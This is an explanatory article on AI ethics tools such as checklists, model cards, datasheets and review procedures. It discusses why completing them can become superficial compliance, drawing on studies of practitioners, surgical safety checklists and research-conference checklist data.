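# AI ethics tools and the risk of superficial compliance

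## What AI ethics tools are and how they are meant to work

An AI ethics tool, also called a "responsible AI tool", is any checklist, template, software package or procedure that helps people who build AI find and address ethical problems, such as a model that treats one group of people worse than another. The usual users are practitioners, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who build and release AI systems. There are many such tools. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) counted 703 entries in March 2024 in the catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

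People disagree about how much good the tools do. Critics call it box-ticking when a team fills in a form without thinking, and the finished form will look much like one filled in with care. Many practitioners, however, speak well of the tools they use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, found wide praise for software that spares teams from writing their own tests from scratch. It also found practitioners who worried that documentation was turning into a compliance exercise.

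### From principles to tools

The tools grew out of disappointment with earlier statements of AI principles. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published such statements, according to Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared existing guidelines and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out.

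Mittelstadt argues that words like "fairness" and "dignity" have several rival meanings, each of which a reasonable person can hold. A statement general enough for everyone to sign leaves the developer to choose among those meanings. Someone who has promised that a model will be fair must still pick a measure of fairness, and *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* puts the number of measures at more than twenty. Medicine also rests on a few abstract principles, but doctors have ethics committees, licensing boards, detailed codes and a long record of past cases to help them apply those principles. AI development had none of these, and Mittelstadt found no proven method for turning its principles into practice. Enforcement was also scarce. Kijewski and colleagues cite an analysis by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, in which only ten of more than 160 documents included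 a practical way to enforce what they promised.

Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers said they would like practical resources to help with ethical questions. They argued that the field had spent enough effort on the "what" of ethical AI and too little on the "how". They searched 425 sources for methods a developer could apply, and arranged what they found by principle and by stage of development. A follow-up paper, *Ethics as a service* (2021), calls such aids "translational tools" because they translate a value into technical specifications. But Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, listed an overabundance of tools as one of five explanations for the continuing gap between principles and practice.

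### Four kinds of tool

There is no agreed way to classify AI ethics tools. Kijewski and colleagues found more than 46 terms for them across 17 earlier reviews, which rarely defined the terms. But most of the tools a team is likely to encounter fall into four kinds: checklists, documentation, testing software and review procedures.

A checklist is a list of questions or tasks that a team works through during a project. Deon, for instance, is a command-line program that generates ethics checklists for data scientists. Its makers hope it will "provoke discussion among good-faith actors", as quoted in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023). A checklist can only prompt people to look for problems, which they may still miss.

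Documentation tools are templates for recording information about a model or dataset. The best known is the model card, a short document stating what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. An author who cannot fill in a field may discover that nobody ran the relevant test, and a later reader may learn that the model is wrong for their task. A datasheet serves the same purpose for a dataset, with set questions about its creation, contents and recommended uses.

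Testing software runs on a model or its data and returns numbers. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is a fairness toolkit, which measures and sometimes reduces differences in how a model treats groups of people. IBM acknowledges in the documentation that the toolkit's metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations".

A review procedure makes examining the system a formal stage of the project. One such procedure is an impact assessment, a structured written account of who a system could harm, how, and what its owners will do about it. Canada's government has made one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a mandatory step in designing and deploying automated decision systems. Some organisations go further and require release approval, which means a named person or body must agree before a system ships.

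In practice, the different kinds of tools overlap. An impact assessment can be a long questionnaire whose answers may rely on numbers from a fairness toolkit, and a reviewer may require a model card before signing off.

### The five steps between a tool and a prevented harm

Consider an invented firm that builds software to rank job applicants. Its model marks people down for gaps in employment, and so it places many mothers below equally able candidates. The firm has adopted a checklist that includes a question about differences between groups. For the checklist to help any of these women, five things have to happen:

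1. The team uses the checklist on this project.
2. Somebody notices the problem, perhaps by comparing the rankings of men and women.
3. That person raises it with someone who can act.
4. The decision changes, so that the firm alters the model or holds back the release.
5. The change works. If the team deletes the employment-gap variable and the model recovers the same information from a history of part-time jobs, the mothers are no better off.

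Each step can happen only if the one before it has happened, so the chance that the tool averts a given problem is a product of conditional probabilities (the upright bar means "given that"):

P(averted) = P(used) × P(noticed | used) × P(raised | noticed) × P(decision changes | raised) × P(change works | decision changes)

The table follows 1,000 problems through the chain. The percentages are inventions for the sake of the arithmetic and come from no study.

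| Step | Invented rate | Problems still on course to be averted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A team uses the tool | 60% | 600 |
| Someone notices the problem | 50% | 300 |
| Someone raises it | 70% | 210 |
| A decision changes | 40% | 84 |
| The change works | 70% | 59 |

The checklist averts about 6% of the problems, although every rate in the table is at least 40%. A company with these figures could truthfully announce that most of its teams use the checklist, but readers would learn very little about harm from that. If the company then makes the checklist compulsory, and use rises to 100% while nothing else changes, the share of problems averted rises to just under 10%. But teams might also start to treat a compulsory checklist as a chore. If noticing drops from 50% to 10% as a result, the share falls to about 2%, a third of what it was when two teams in five ignored the tool.

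This calculation is crude because it counts problems that the team would have caught anyway as the tool's successes, and leaves out the chance that a concern dismissed at first will be raised again later with more support. It also treats all tools alike, although a fairness toolkit mainly helps people notice problems, while a release approval directly affects the decision. Still, it shows why evidence that teams use a tool is not evidence of its effects.

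Interviews with people who work on AI suggest that each of the later steps can happen without the next. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems for work against human trafficking. They followed ethical concerns through four moments: perceiving a concern, judging its weight, acting on it and building the response into the system. These moments resemble the steps above, though the study was not about ethics tools. Some concerns never became visible. Asked whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, one participant in data-driven investigations replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Other concerns were clear to the person who held them but were not addressed. A researcher with a prototype for assessing the risk of forced labour at sea concluded that developing it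 responsibly meant working closely with the people it would affect, but had no money, contacts or mandate to do so, and the prototype remained unfinished.

One concern did shape a finished product. An organisation building a chatbot for people who might be victims assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so it shipped the chatbot with no accounts, a quick-exit button and sessions that reset after two hours of inactivity. Other concerns stalled, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel write that recognising an ethical problem did not guarantee action. The sample is small and the interviewees were describing their own conduct, but they worked in a field organised around preventing exploitation, so indifference is unlikely to explain why those concerns stalled.

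### Superficial compliance and ethical engagement

Superficial compliance is completing a tool's required steps without the thought, discussion or change that those steps exist to produce. The team uses the tool, but the rest of the chain does not follow. The chain can break immediately, when an engineer answers "not applicable" to every question without looking at the data. It can also break later, when someone records a real problem on the form but nobody discusses it, or when the discussion takes place after the launch date can no longer be changed. Morley and colleagues gave an early warning about this when they published their collection of methods. They said developers should not try to complete one task from every cell of the table, since this would only promote ethics by "tick-box".

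Ethical engagement is noticing a possible harm, discussing it, and letting the discussion affect what the team builds or releases. It covers the middle of the chain, from noticing to deciding. A team can engage with a concern and still decide to go ahead. One team in the trafficking study considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline practitioners supported the idea, but the team weighed the benefit against the danger to the workers and left the photographs out. If the team had instead chosen to collect photographs with tight limits on access, that would also have counted as engagement, because the decision was still open when the discussion took place. Engagement does not ensure success, since a sincere and well-argued change can fail to work.

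Both terms describe how a team uses a tool on a particular occasion, so the same template can produce engagement in one office and superficial compliance in another. Researchers call an organisation-wide gap between formal procedures and what staff do "decoupling", a term that *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) takes from earlier work on AI ethics teams in companies.

Superficial compliance is easy to confuse with "ethics washing", the critics' term for deliberately deceiving the public. Mittelstadt reports the charge that many statements of principle, especially those sponsored by industry, were virtue signalling to delay regulation, and he finds it "difficult to dismiss". Deception requires someone who knows that the claim is misleading and an audience to mislead, but superficial compliance requires neither. A tired engineer may rush through a form that no outsider will read, for a system she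 believes is harmless. The two can occur together, as when a manager publishes superficially completed forms as proof of care. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Both ignorance and motive played a part, and an observer could not easily tell how much each contributed.

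A team can use an ethics tool honestly and still fail to prevent harm because the tool measures the wrong thing or the team misreads it. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, warn that tools nobody has checked can create "a false sense of assurance". Misreading a sound tool has a similar effect. In one of the studies that Deng and colleagues review, participants who thought a model might be biased by sex tried to fix it by deleting or ignoring that information, which fairness researchers have long considered inadequate. These participants had engaged with the problem but lacked the knowledge to solve it. An organisation needs to know why its use of a tool is failing, because more diligence won't fix a measure that misses the harm, and better software won't help if the team never reads the output.

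### Whom the tools serve

Every tool reflects some assumption about who will do the ethical work and what that work involves. Wong and colleagues looked for these assumptions in the tools' own text. In mid-2021 they searched as a practitioner might, with phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit", and followed references in research papers. They found 57 candidates and kept 27, chosen for variety and for signs that people used them. Technology companies helped make 16 of the 27, universities six and non-profit bodies six. Eleven included open-source code, and only two were checklists.

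Most of these toolkits presented ethics as technical work that one data scientist or one small team does on a model, even where their makers wrote that fairness was both a social and a technical problem. Many toolkits urged users to consult people outside the company, but offered little guidance on how to find those people or what role they should play. The makers also assumed, often without saying so, that a design improves when an individual reflects or a team has a conversation. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO recommends that every team member feel able to raise a flag and pause the work. The toolkits largely did not address what happens to a junior engineer who raises the flag a week before launch. Only one toolkit, Design Ethically, included material on workplace organising.

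Measured against the five steps, the toolkits offered help with noticing a problem but were written largely on the assumption that people would raise it and that decisions would change. This evidence is limited because Wong and colleagues did not draw a representative sample, and because documents show what designers intended, which may differ from what users do. They do not want toolkits abolished. A portable format lets one company use a method from another, but they object that much of the local context is lost in the transfer.

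In a wider survey, Kuehnert and colleagues began with 1,313 papers, discarded those that were off the subject, purely conceptual or too narrow, and ended with 226 tools. They sorted these by six roles, from organisational leaders to the communities a system affects, and by nine stages, from deciding whether to build a system to monitoring it after release. Their percentages describe only the 82 tools whose makers reported some kind of validation, and one tool can count under several headings. Of those 82, 78.0% addressed developers and 53.7% addressed designers, a group that here includes product managers, while 18.3% addressed leaders, 11.0% end-users and 9.8% affected communities. Statistical modelling featured in 59.8% of the tools and data processing in 53.7%, compared with 23.2% for deployment and 17.1% for the initial decision about whether to build the system. Two tools, an accountability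 framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, covered all nine stages.

The few tools for affected people tend to be used late. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a browser extension that identifies who may be targeting its users with political advertisements, but only after the targeting has happened. They found just one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, that gives affected communities a say in whether a system should exist.

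Executives who could postpone a launch or cancel a project have far fewer tools to choose from than developers who can find faults in the data or the model. This is a practical problem, even though developers make many of the important decisions and the number of tools is only a rough measure of the help available. A single release approval with real authority, for example, might change more decisions than a dozen fairness packages.

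## Ethics checklists

A checklist can remind people of known steps that they might forget, and it can make them discuss risks that nobody has identified yet. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a list for operating theatres that does both. Before the first incision, the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, which is a reminder. During the same pause, the surgeon talks through the critical steps of the operation and the expected blood loss, which depend on the case and so can't be written on the list beforehand.

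*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI ethics checklists should mostly prompt discussion. Reminders help when experts agree on the right step and the main danger is that someone will skip it. But people who build AI disagree about what fairness requires, the possible harms differ from product to product, and no technical fix is certain to remove them. Madaio and colleagues consider structural engineering a closer model, because its checklists are used to make sure that the people responsible for a building have met and discussed its risks. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely studied how well those checklists work.

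Some ethical questions suit a checklist. A team can look up whether a licence permits commercial use of a dataset, and a yes-or-no box may be enough to record the answer. However, Madaio and colleagues found that most AI ethics checklists also frame complex decisions as yes-or-no questions. One such question is whether a company has a process for assessing its product's risks, and a company can truthfully answer yes without having assessed any risk well.

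### A fairness checklist made with practitioners

Few existing checklists appeared to have been designed with practitioners' help, so Madaio and colleagues set out to write one with the people who would use it. They recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The researchers began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes about how teams handled fairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues wrote a first draft, using existing lists and earlier research.

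They revised the draft over two rounds of 90-minute workshops. The first round had eight workshops and 19 participants, and the second had 19 workshops and 21 participants. Participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, and coloured dots beside items that their team would find especially easy or hard. In the second round, participants also discussed storyboards, sketches of the checklist working well or badly inside a company, and drew their own.

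The checklist covers six stages of a project: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. In the first draft, each stage had between six and fourteen items, most of them instructions to examine or discuss something. At the first stage, for example, a team considers how the system could harm different groups of people, and how those harms compare with the benefits each group can expect. The checklist has no pass mark, and teams define their own criteria for fairness.

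Medical researchers use the term "pause points" for the moments when a team stops to go through a checklist. Madaio and colleagues asked participants where their projects already paused, and most could name a suitable moment for every stage. Two tasks fitted badly into existing routines. Participants doubted that they had the money or the methods to consult the people a system might affect. They also expected trouble monitoring fairness after launch, when their teams usually tracked revenue, speed and user numbers instead. Madaio and colleagues kept both tasks in the checklist.

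Many participants hoped that a formal process would protect people who raise concerns. Fairness work in their companies depended on a few committed individuals and often on chance, such as two engineers who sat near each other happening to discuss a problem. One participant said that without a set moment for speaking up, the only option was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others feared for their careers. If the checklist puts fairness on the agenda, an engineer who asks about harm is doing what the meeting is for and has less reason to fear being labeled a troublemaker.

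Accessibility, the work of making software usable by disabled people, offered a precedent. One participant recalled that after their company introduced accessibility checks, "for a while teams wouldn't block shipping and now they definitely block shipping". Many participants thought a fairness checklist would have a similar effect only if senior leaders made fairness a priority.

Several participants also feared that a checklist would make it seem that a team can guarantee fairness by completing a form. One remembered colleagues who had finished a security checklist and wrongly concluded that their software was secure. Another said that an item based on a numerical target would be easy to game. A third thought that the way companies reward product managers encourages them to appear to have done the right thing.

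Yet some participants wanted fairness tied to performance measures, because they struggled to justify work that did not improve those measures. One suggested that a vice-president review each division's fairness rating (red, yellow or green) every quarter. This might secure time for fairness work, but it would also give managers a reason to report a green rating.

These are practitioners' expectations. Madaio and colleagues planned to test the checklist with working teams but had not yet done so. People who volunteer for a fairness workshop also probably care more about fairness than most of their colleagues do.

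### Adapting the checklist and owning the result

Four years later, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the work of fitting the same checklist to a particular team. The researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Three practitioners had used the fairness checklist, one had used Deon, and two had used checklists unrelated to ethics. The other seven had used none, so they could only describe what they would do. Participants edited the checklist while thinking aloud and sketched how it would fit into their team's work.

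Practitioners wanted to change a lot about the checklists. A consultant who worked on health data added rules about medical privacy and went through the list with the team in a meeting at the start of each project. Others wanted to skip stages that did not apply to them or regroup the items by theme. One would have preferred to add the items to the existing privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. Deon has templates that users can edit, but they need to know how to use GitHub, a site for sharing code, or a command line. As Madaio and colleagues point out, not everyone involved in ethics work has those skills.

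The hardest part of designing the checklist was turning questions into tasks. One participant loved an item about whom the system would give power to or take power from, but expected teammates to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" A checklist has to prompt discussion and guide action, and these aims conflict. A broad question can start a discussion without giving anyone a specific task, while people can easily schedule a narrow task but also check it off without thinking.

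Adapting the list could be a form of ethical engagement. The health consultant's team had agreed early on that its model should include race and gender, because without them the team could not measure whether the model affected groups differently. When someone later questioned the choice, the team could refer back to that conversation. Another participant thought that after a team had gone through the list a few times, people's awareness would matter more than the completed template.

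Participants were much less sure who owned the result. They expected product or project managers to adapt the checklist but could not say who would judge whether an item was complete. Several wanted an approver, but most thought nobody on their team had the expertise. They also did not know who could stop a release if a test found that a system worked worse for one group, and one said, "We don't have a clear owner of this".

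The consultant worried that people might treat the checklist as "busywork" if a compliance officer made every project complete it. The consultant preferred to give data scientists a way to force a conversation with decision-makers, but admitted that the checklist was meant for people "engaging in good faith" and could not create good faith in a company that lacked it.

Defenders of checklists reply that they can be designed to include discussion. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a group exercise that starts with a deliberately incomplete checklist. Small groups look for ethical problems in a realistic case, select the most serious, and choose no more than eight measures to deal with them. The limit makes participants argue about priorities. In eleven pilot sessions with engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students, participants' backgrounds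 affected which problems they noticed. Technical experts sometimes focused on one technical problem and missed others, while participants with legal training turned quickly to privacy and discrimination.

Even with a trainer present, the closing discussion risked becoming a series of groups reading out their lists. Prégent and Grinbaum made only informal observations and did not measure what participants learned. Their cases were also fictional, so finding a serious problem did not threaten any participant's launch.

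### The record in aviation and surgery

A series of airline crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study how commercial pilots used their checklists, which had been in place for years. Madaio and colleagues recount that pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items, or ran several together, when they believed another check already covered them. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. The aviation researchers recommended fitting each list to the airline's way of working and having one pilot read out each item while the other confirms it. Although checklists have succeeded in aviation, this history shows that trained professionals can skip simple steps even when their own lives are at stake.

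Surgery has better data on checklists. Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization between October 2007 and September 2008. A local lead in each hospital received information about the hospital's weak points, trained the staff and adapted the list to local routines. Teams went through the items aloud at three pauses. The researchers compared patients treated before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

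Hospitals in many countries soon adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
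|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 hospitals in eight countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not statistically significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not statistically significant) |
| Source of the outcome data | Trained data collectors and clinical teams | Administrative health records |

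Checklists may still have modestly reduced deaths in Ontario, since the result's margin of error runs from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of about 3%. But a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate fell by nearly half, is unlikely.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals did not use the checklist as often as they said. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, thought those figures were unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. If he is right, Ontario is a large case of superficial compliance. However, Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations, so their data cannot show whether the checklist was weak or was used carelessly.

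A second explanation is that the checklist was only part of what changed in the eight hospitals. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the list itself or the accompanying change in culture deserves the credit. The figures give some support to this explanation. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell sharply even though the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety measures they tracked rose only from 34.2% to 56.7%. Urbach and colleagues note that other studies found effects of this size only when the checklist came with team training or a wider safety programme. But 97 of their 101 hospitals had also run some special programme or training. Lack of training can explain the difference only if those programmes were much weaker, and the study does not describe them in enough detail to tell.

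Ontario's patients also faced lower risks, with 61% going home the same day, so a checklist had less harm to prevent. However, Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients or those who stayed in hospital. The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit, because it did not compare its hospitals with any that lacked the checklist. In a reply published by Longwoods, doctors including one who had helped hospitals across Canada adopt the checklist wrote that they were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions" of the Ontario study.

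Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital that combined the checklist with team training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and the overall infection rate barely changed. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, linked use of the list to fewer deaths but not clearly to fewer infections. The link with deaths may arise because well-run hospitals are more likely to use checklists. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies, all of which compared periods or followed groups of patients without assigning the checklist at random.

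The analogy therefore supports AI ethics checklists less than the 2009 figures suggest. A company that makes a checklist compulsory and publishes completion rates resembles Ontario more than the eight hospitals. It will also find it harder than a hospital would to learn whether the checklist works. A hospital can count deaths within 30 days, but an unfair ranking system may harm people whom the company never meets and who never learn why they didn't get a job.

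### Research-conference checklists

Companies usually keep their completed checklists private, but academic conferences have collected thousands. Since 2020, leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, have required authors to complete a checklist with each paper they submit. The first version covered reproducibility, or whether other researchers could repeat the work. Authors had to state whether they had reported details such as the computing equipment they used, but they did not have to report those details.

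Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 of these responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but the 664 submissions with "yes" for every item had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the submission form. They cannot tell which ones, because a thorough paper would also have "yes" in every box.

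Researchers also looked for signs that the checklist had changed what authors report. Eight of ten items were more common after the checklist was introduced than in 50 papers from 2018 that earlier researchers had checked by hand. But the later figures are authors' own claims. At NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of submissions in 2019, and the figure dropped to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. Overstatement on that scale could account for much of the apparent improvement. At two of the NLP conferences, 77% of reviewers found the checklist somewhat or very useful.

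Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the responses to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, did this for its 2025 papers, using a newer checklist with questions on ethics. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. By their count, 53% of main-track authors dismissed the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?"

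In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), some answers contradicted each other. For example, authors said that they had not used or created any data, code or models, and then said that they had documented them. This is good evidence of carelessness, although a confusing form may have caused some of the errors. Jinnath and Zhao also found that 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers were inadequate, but this finding is weaker because they failed any explanation of ten words or fewer. "We collected no personal data" would fail even where it was true and sufficient. The researchers acknowledge that word count is a crude test.

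Careless answers are hard to prevent by redesigning a form. One proposed remedy would disable the follow-up questions after a "no". This would eliminate contradictory answers without making any author more careful, and it would remove one of the few visible signs that an author had rushed. Another would set a minimum length for explanations, which authors could meet by padding.

Jinnath and Zhao found more direct evidence in the papers themselves. Some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not have time to check systematically how often this happened. Completed forms can show patterns of careless answering across thousands of papers, but checking whether an answer is true requires reading the paper. Neither the forms nor the papers can show whether an author thought about a risk early enough to change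 the research.

### Rewriting one question for a CV-screening system

Consider again the invented firm whose software ranks job applicants and marks them down for gaps in employment. Suppose its checklist includes this item:

*Have we tested for bias? Yes/no.*

The team runs the model on 1,000 old applications, half of them from women. (These numbers are invented too.) The model shortlists 100 of the 500 men, or 20%, and 90 of the 500 women, or 18%. An engineer truthfully ticks "yes". That answer would also be true if the model had shortlisted no women, because the item records only that a test took place. A team can game the item by running any test and ignoring the result.

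The firm could add a pass mark:

*Do the shortlisting rates for men and women differ by less than five percentage points? Yes/no.*

The model passes, with a difference of two points. But it shortlists only six of the 120 women who have been out of work for a year or more (5%), compared with 84 of the other 380 women (22%). The average for all women obscures this disparity. A team whose model failed this test could pass it by shortlisting more women without career gaps, which would not help the returning mothers.

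A third version requires the groups affected, the evidence, an owner and a decision. The owner and decision parts address the confusion over ownership that Madaio and colleagues found in 2024. The table compares a careful answer to each part with a superficial one.

| Part of the item | A careful answer | An answer that fills the space |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups could the system wrongly rank low? | Women, older people, disabled people, and anyone returning to work after a year or more | "Men and women" |
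| What is the evidence for each group? | The model shortlisted 6 of 120 women with long gaps. Recruiters who read the same CVs with the dates hidden chose 27. We have no data on disability. | "Fairness metrics run, no major issues" |
| Who owns the problem? | The head of product, who can postpone the release | "The data science team" |
| What did the owner decide, and why? | Postpone the release, remove the penalty for gaps and repeat the test, because the model is rejecting good candidates | "Risk accepted, will monitor" |

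A determined team can game this version as well. It can list only the groups it expects to do well, test on an old set of applications with few long gaps, or name an owner too junior to delay anything. It can also accept the risk every time. A language model can fill in all four parts with plausible text in seconds.

A false or evasive answer is easier to catch when a checklist item requires claims that another person can check. A reviewer can open the test results, ask whether the named owner has ever postponed a release, and add a group that the team left out. If forty forms in a row end in "risk accepted", the reviewer has reason to read some of them closely, though the risks may have been small.

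This checking takes time, which small teams especially lack. The firm would do better to use the long version only for the few questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone, and keep a tick-box for the dataset licence.

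## Model cards, datasheets and other documentation

Documentation describes what a team has made, whereas a checklist guides the team through its work. The two best-known templates, the datasheet for datasets and the model card for models, date from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from the electronics industry, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Datasets had no standard equivalent, so an engineer could download a million photographs without learning who was in them or whether those people had consented.

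### What the documents contain

A datasheet is a list of about fifty questions about a dataset, in seven stages: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some questions are matters of record, such as who paid for the dataset, but others take more thought. The author has to state whether the people in the data consented to its use, how much the workers who collected it earned, and whether there are any tasks nobody should use it for.

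*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of a page or two with nine sections. They cover the model's details, its intended use, the factors relevant to its performance, the metrics, the test data, the training data, the quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and any caveats or recommendations. "Factors" are the groups and conditions that might affect how well the model works, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph. The quantitative analyses give results for each group separately and for combinations of groups. The combinations matter because a face-analysis system can have acceptable results for women as a whole and for people with darker skin as a whole, and still do badly for darker-skinned women.

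Model cards, datasheets and similar documents could reduce harm by prompting their authors to check for problems or by warning their readers about them. At a hypothetical firm whose software ranks job applicants, a data scientist who has to report results for people with career gaps may realise that nobody has tested the software on this group, and then test it. Or a second company, thinking of licensing the software, may read that it works badly for such people and choose a different product.

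Authors can learn something from writing a document even if nobody reads it, and readers can benefit from an accurate document even if its author gave it little thought. How much the author reflects depends heavily on timing. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read most of the questions before they collect any data, when they can still change their plans, and to write the answers afterwards. A team that first reads the questions a week before launch can do little more than inform its readers.

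Gebru and colleagues spent about two years revising the datasheet questions, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They deleted a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations" and moved its questions into the sections on the relevant stages, because teams were more likely to answer them there. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced questions about compliance with factual ones, so that engineers would not have to make legal judgements.

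### An experiment with engineers who read a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps readers notice ethical problems. She recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, and gave them all the same fictional assignment. In it, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would detect faces on its security cameras, and later recognise repeat offenders and spot "suspicious behaviour". They received a sample of 171 photographs and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data, talking aloud as they worked.

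Boyd had built several problems into the task. About 89% of the photographs appeared to show white people and 71% men, so a system trained on them might make more mistakes about everyone else. The people in the photographs may not have agreed to their use, and the plan to predict suspicious behaviour was questionable. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet, which acknowledged the skewed demographics and the uncertain consent. No participant knew that the study was about ethics. In an interview afterwards, Boyd moved gradually from general questions about their plans to a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

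| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised an issue had a datasheet but did not open it. Four of the seven who raised issues unprompted first did so while reading the datasheet. One participant joked while reading it and repeatedly asked "do I care?", but then read that no one had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The participant admitted to feeling uncomfortable and to thinking "beyond the immediate task at hand".

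The numbers are small. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this wide in their favour would still appear by chance about 15% of the time. Boyd also points out that participants without a datasheet may have noticed problems but kept quiet because they thought them irrelevant to the task. In that case, the datasheet would still have been useful, because it showed participants that ethics was part of the job.

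Participants' decisions are harder to compare, because few made firm ones in the time available. Four participants, all with a datasheet, considered replacing the dataset. One person without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Most proposed remedies dealt with the lack of diversity in the photographs, but participants disagreed about the goal. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, while others wanted the data to match the shops' customers. Two considered digitally darkening the skin of white people in the photographs. Many participants worried about privacy and consent, but only two suggested doing anything about them.

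The experiment shows how a good datasheet might help a reader. Boyd wrote the document herself and made it candid about the data's main flaws, and the participants risked nothing by criticising an imaginary client. Her interviews also suggest that asking engineers whether they see a problem may be a simpler way to achieve some of the same effect. Every participant without a datasheet named at least one ethical issue by the end, five of them as soon as she asked. However, Boyd warns that a question repeated at every meeting could eventually produce a habitual "no".

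### Why authors drift away from ethical questions

Readers can learn from a datasheet only if its author has written something informative. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, asked them to fill in a 15-page Word document of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again.

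Of the 11 completed datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the follow-up request for a description. The wording is weak here, despite the designers' efforts, because many datasheet questions still open with "Is there" or "Does the dataset", which lets a hurried author stop at "yes". Five participants answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used.

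Participants valued documentation mostly because it would help new colleagues, make datasets easier to find and spare the author from interruptions. They wanted to record whether company policy allowed a given use of the data, and gave much less attention to whether that use was wise. One participant objected to "speculating on potential impact" and thought the document should simply list approved uses. Few saw any connection between the questions and responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, and some needed more than one prompt.

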